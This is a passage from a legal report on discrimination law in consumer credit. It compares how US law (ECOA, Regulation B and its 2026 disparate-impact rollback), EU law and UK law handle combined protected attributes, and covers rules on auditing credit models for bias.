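The main American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, bars lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects applicants who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights.

Parenthood is not on the list, but Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives parents some protection. A lender may not ask whether an applicant plans to have children, or use statistics on how likely a group is to have children and lose income as a result. However, it may ask how many dependants an applicant has and consider the cost of supporting them.

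Young applicants have less protection than the list suggests. ECOA allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. An American lender using such a system could therefore lawfully deduct points from a 23-year-old for being young.

National origin does not include citizenship, and Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status. Another federal law, which dates to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, bars intentional discrimination against noncitizens in contracts. Federal courts in California have allowed noncitizens to sue lenders under that law.

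For home loans, the Fair Housing Act also protects people who live with children under 18, but it does not cover age or marital status. Someone refused a mortgage for being a young single parent would have to bring the age and marital status claims under ECOA and the parenthood claim under the Fair Housing Act. If the same person were refused a car loan, neither law would cover parenthood.

American courts have moved away from the trial court's refusal in *DeGraffenreid* to combine race and sex. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court accepted that an employer can be liable for discriminating against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), another appeals court allowed older women to bring combined claims of sex and age discrimination, including one of disparate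 impact. Some courts have been more cautious, such as the trial court in *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), which limited such claims to two attributes because it feared that the number of subgroups would otherwise become unmanageable.

These were employment cases, and credit cases are much rarer. In *Matthews v. New Century Mortgage Corp.* (2002), a federal court in Ohio let older unmarried women pursue claims that they had been targeted for predatory loans. ECOA lists protected attributes in much the same way as employment law, so there is a good argument for combining them. However, no federal appeals court seems to have settled the question for credit.

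### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

For almost 50 years, Regulation B stated that Congress intended disparate impact (the "effects test") to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, reversed this position in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that it published on April 22 and that took effect on July 21.

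Under the old effects test, a lender whose neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would meet that need about as well. Under the new text, ECOA does not provide for this test and prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

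The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the language about the effects of an action that the Supreme Court has looked for when deciding whether other laws cover disparate impact. Federal employment law, for example, prohibits certain practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making housing "unavailable". ECOA only bars lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" the listed attributes.

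Opponents point to another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Like ECOA, it prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court said in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau replies that a nearby exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if that Act covers disparate impact, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Bureau does not dispute that the report supports them, but argues that a report cannot override the statute's text. The Bureau's reading is far from certain because that text is similar to the home loan provision. The Supreme Court has read that provision to cover disparate impact, though it gave little explanation.

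The Bureau also raises a constitutional concern that lenders trying to avoid unequal results will start treating applicants differently by race or sex. Some opponents answered that credit is not a contest for a fixed number of places, so helping one group need not harm another. But that depends on whether the lender has a fixed amount to lend.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals. Consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress opposed it, while many industry groups supported it. Some supporters said disparate impact discouraged innovation, and the Bureau added that it could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the Bureau could not quantify the expected savings for lenders. It acknowledged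 that some consumers might have less legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the changes:

- The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, says that the complaint challenges the rule's legal basis, its cost-benefit analysis, the 32-day comment period and the acting director's authority. The plaintiff did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.
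- The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as described by Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Consumer Law Center, which is critical of the rule, is one of the organisations representing them.

Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the second suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

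Applicants can still ask a court to apply disparate impact under ECOA. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Two appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under ECOA, although the Supreme Court vacated one of their decisions on other grounds. In the other, *Miller v. American Express* (1982), the company had cancelled a widow's card under an automatic policy because her husband, the main account holder, had died. The court held that she did not need to prove intent to discriminate.

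### Why the change matters for subgroups

Suppose an American lender had a model like the Spanish one, which gave young married borrowers less favourable results without using age or marital status. ECOA covers both attributes. If a court accepted the combination, the case under the old test could go as follows:

1. The applicants show that the model refuses a disproportionate share of young married people.
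2. The lender shows that its inputs help predict repayment.
3. The applicants show that another model would predict about as well with a smaller gap.

The third step gave lenders a legal reason to search for equally accurate but fairer models. Under the new rule, the applicants would have to show that someone intended the inputs to disadvantage them. The lender's developers probably had no such intention, since a gap can arise without one. Even if the lender discovered the gap and kept the model for its accuracy, that might not prove intent, because American courts generally distinguish knowing about a harmful effect from intending it.

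The old test did not cover parenthood as such, and a very small subgroup could fail to prove its case, as in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. Applicants also rarely see enough of a lender's data to find a gap between groups. Much of the practical loss may therefore be in supervision, because federal examiners can inspect models and records that applicants cannot.

The rule also restricts lenders that want to help disadvantaged subgroups. ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes, which can lend only to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary of the regulation, says that these programmes may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the new restrictions apply only to programmes run by for-profit organisations. A bank therefore could not run one for single mothers.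 It might still run one for young single people, but the NCLC says it would need evidence that each participant's age and marital status would otherwise prevent them from getting credit.

### Stronger protection in some states

Federal law sets only a minimum. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may violate state law.

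Massachusetts has applied its law to an automated credit model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to test its model for disparate impact. The state said that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Either practice could harm young immigrants, but the settlement did not establish a legal rule on claims of combined discrimination.

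A 2024 California law, SB 1137, explicitly added combinations of protected characteristics to the state's main civil rights laws from January 2025. One of these laws, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, applies to businesses in general and covers characteristics including sex, race, marital status, citizenship, primary language and immigration status. A lender that deliberately refused unmarried immigrant women could therefore face a single combined claim. However, Unruh Act claims generally require intentional discrimination, so the change may not help people harmed by a neutral model. For home loans, California's housing law also covers discriminatory effects.

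### European Union

European Union law still covers indirect discrimination, but it gives weaker protection against combined discrimination. The leading case is *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a retired lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme required members to marry or enter a civil partnership before they turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so gay men of his age could not have met the condition.

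The Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or age. It then held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination if neither succeeded separately. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had argued that it should consider their combined effect. The court's approach resembles a single-attribute test because it checks each characteristic separately, and in credit it could miss the same subgroups.

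Some later directives do name intersectional discrimination. The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive includes it in the definition of discrimination, but only for pay. A 2024 directive on equality bodies lets those bodies consider it in their work to prevent discrimination. Neither gives a rejected credit applicant a claim against the lender for combined discrimination.

European protection also varies by attribute and by area of life, as Haipola notes in a thesis on automated decisions. Older directives prohibit discrimination by sex and by ethnic origin in services, including credit, but the directive on age covers only employment. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending it to services, but the member states could not agree.

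The new Consumer Credit Directive fills part of this gap. It has applied since November 20, 2026, to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including loans as small as those in the Spanish study. Lenders may not discriminate against legal residents of the EU because of their nationality or place of residence, or on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include sex, age, language, ethnic origin, social origin and property, but the directive does not mention combinations of grounds. Lenders can still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

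It is unclear how far the ban on nationality discrimination applies to credit models. In a case before Lithuania's Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson (2026), a bank answered a complaint about citizenship by saying it applied the same objective criteria to everyone. If true, this would rebut a claim of direct discrimination, but it would not by itself rebut a claim that a neutral criterion, such as a long domestic credit history, disadvantages foreigners.

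National law can go further. Spain's 2022 equality law defines intersectional discrimination as a specific form of discrimination that arises when several grounds interact. The law covers financial services, and its grounds include age, sex, socioeconomic situation and any other personal or social circumstance. Young parents refused credit by a Spanish lender today would therefore have a stronger basis for a combined claim than the borrowers in the microloan study, whose loans all predate the law. The lender could still argue that the difference in repayment justified its decisions.

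The AI Act takes a different approach, regulating the systems themselves. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which will bring additional duties from December 2, 2027:

- Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.
- They must document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it.
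- Lenders must assess the risks to the fundamental rights of the groups that the system is likely to affect.
- People refused credit can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

None of these duties specifically requires tests on combinations of attributes. A lender could compare women with men, and separately young applicants with old ones, and argue that it had examined its data for bias. As in *Parris*, a gap that appears only in a combination may not be unlawful under EU law, so the reference to unlawful discrimination may not cover it. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask for subgroup results when assessing the risks to particular groups.

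### United Kingdom

Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would prohibit treating someone less favourably because of a combination of two protected characteristics, but it has never taken effect. The government decided in 2011 not to bring it into force, citing the cost to business.

British courts have therefore had to rely on the separate grounds. In *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), a case brought by an Asian woman, the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal must consider race and sex separately and have evidence for each. In a later employment case, *Ministry of Defence v DeBique* (2010), the appeal tribunal was more open to combined claims. Tilern DeBique, a soldier from St Vincent and a single mother, had to be available for duty at all times, but immigration rules prevented her from bringing a relative to Britain to look after her child. The tribunal accepted that the two rules together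 put her at a particular disadvantage, and it warned against always dividing discrimination into separate categories.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised new equality legislation. In April 2025, it asked for evidence on how to strengthen protection against combined discrimination. Bringing section 14 into force would be the simplest step, but it would do little about credit models because the section covers only direct discrimination and only two characteristics at a time. The section also leaves out marriage and maternity, and parenthood is not a protected characteristic.

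Young borrowers have little protection in any case, because British lenders may take age into account if their risk assessment uses relevant information from a reliable source. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty may be more useful. It requires financial firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, though it does not require equal outcomes. The groups can combine several characteristics, so a lender could monitor outcomes for young single parents.

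### Using protected attributes in models and audits

Many of the correction methods described earlier need data on applicants' attributes, and some use those data when making decisions. In the United States, setting a different cut-off for women or married people would generally count as treating applicants differently on a prohibited basis. Using sex as a model input generally would too, even if it made the predictions more accurate. European and British law also generally prohibit lenders from using sex in this way.

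The law is less clear on whether American lenders may use attributes such as sex in training alone, for example to reweight past loans. The finished model would not take an applicant's sex as an input, but the developer would have used sex to adjust the model. The CFPB's constitutional argument could encourage challenges to this practice. Choosing between two models of similar accuracy is probably safer because the lender applies the same rule to everyone, although a critic could object that the lender chose the rule for its effect on particular groups.

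Testing is easier to defend than changing decisions. Regulation B limits asking applicants about attributes such as race and sex, but it exempts self-tests, such as a lender's survey of a sample of applicants to check its own compliance. If the lender corrects any likely violations it finds, the results may be privileged, meaning regulators and applicants cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover an ordinary statistical analysis of existing loan files. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm in the new rule that they could still infer applicants' demographics to check for disparities. The Bureau declined to add guidance but did not prohibit the practice.

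In the European Union, the strictest data protection rules apply to special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to sex, age, marital status, parenthood or nationality. Lenders can therefore often test for the combinations in the Spanish study under the ordinary rules, provided they have a lawful reason to hold the data and collect no more than they need.

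Testing by ethnic origin is harder. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using special categories of data to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, so these data can help audit a model only if they are kept out of its inputs.

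British law specifically allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to review whether they treat groups equally. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, and anyone can ask an organisation in writing to stop using their data.

### Class and other attributes the law leaves out

A combined claim can include only attributes that the law covers. The table compares how the main laws treat the attributes discussed in this report. It omits stronger state and national rules.

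| | US, all credit (ECOA) | US, home loans (Fair Housing Act) | EU Consumer Credit Directive | UK Equality Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes, but sound scoring systems may use it | No | Yes | Lenders may use it to assess risk |
| Marital status | Yes | No | Not named | Not in services |
| Parenthood | No | Yes, if living with children under 18 | Not named | Only pregnancy and the 26 weeks after birth |
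| Nationality | National origin, not citizenship | National origin, not citizenship | Yes, for legal residents | Yes |
| Socioeconomic class | Only income from public assistance | No | Social origin and property | No |

Class is the hardest attribute to protect because lenders have good reason to consider some parts of it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to examine income and expenses, and ignoring these would lead to loans that people could not repay. The case for protection is stronger for family background, schooling and neighbourhood, which may count against an applicant whose own finances are sound. The Finnish tribunal accepted a complaint about place of residence. Similar claims could draw on the EU Charter, which refers to social origin, and Spanish law, which refers to socioeconomic situation.

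The UK's Equality Act also contains a duty, in force in Scotland and Wales, to consider socioeconomic disadvantage. But the duty applies to public authorities making strategic decisions, not to private lenders.

The lack of protection for class also affects claims based on other attributes. If a lender refuses a single mother with a low income, it can respond that it also refuses married men with the same income. This comparison leaves out the disadvantage that comes from her income, even if she earns little because she is raising a child alone.
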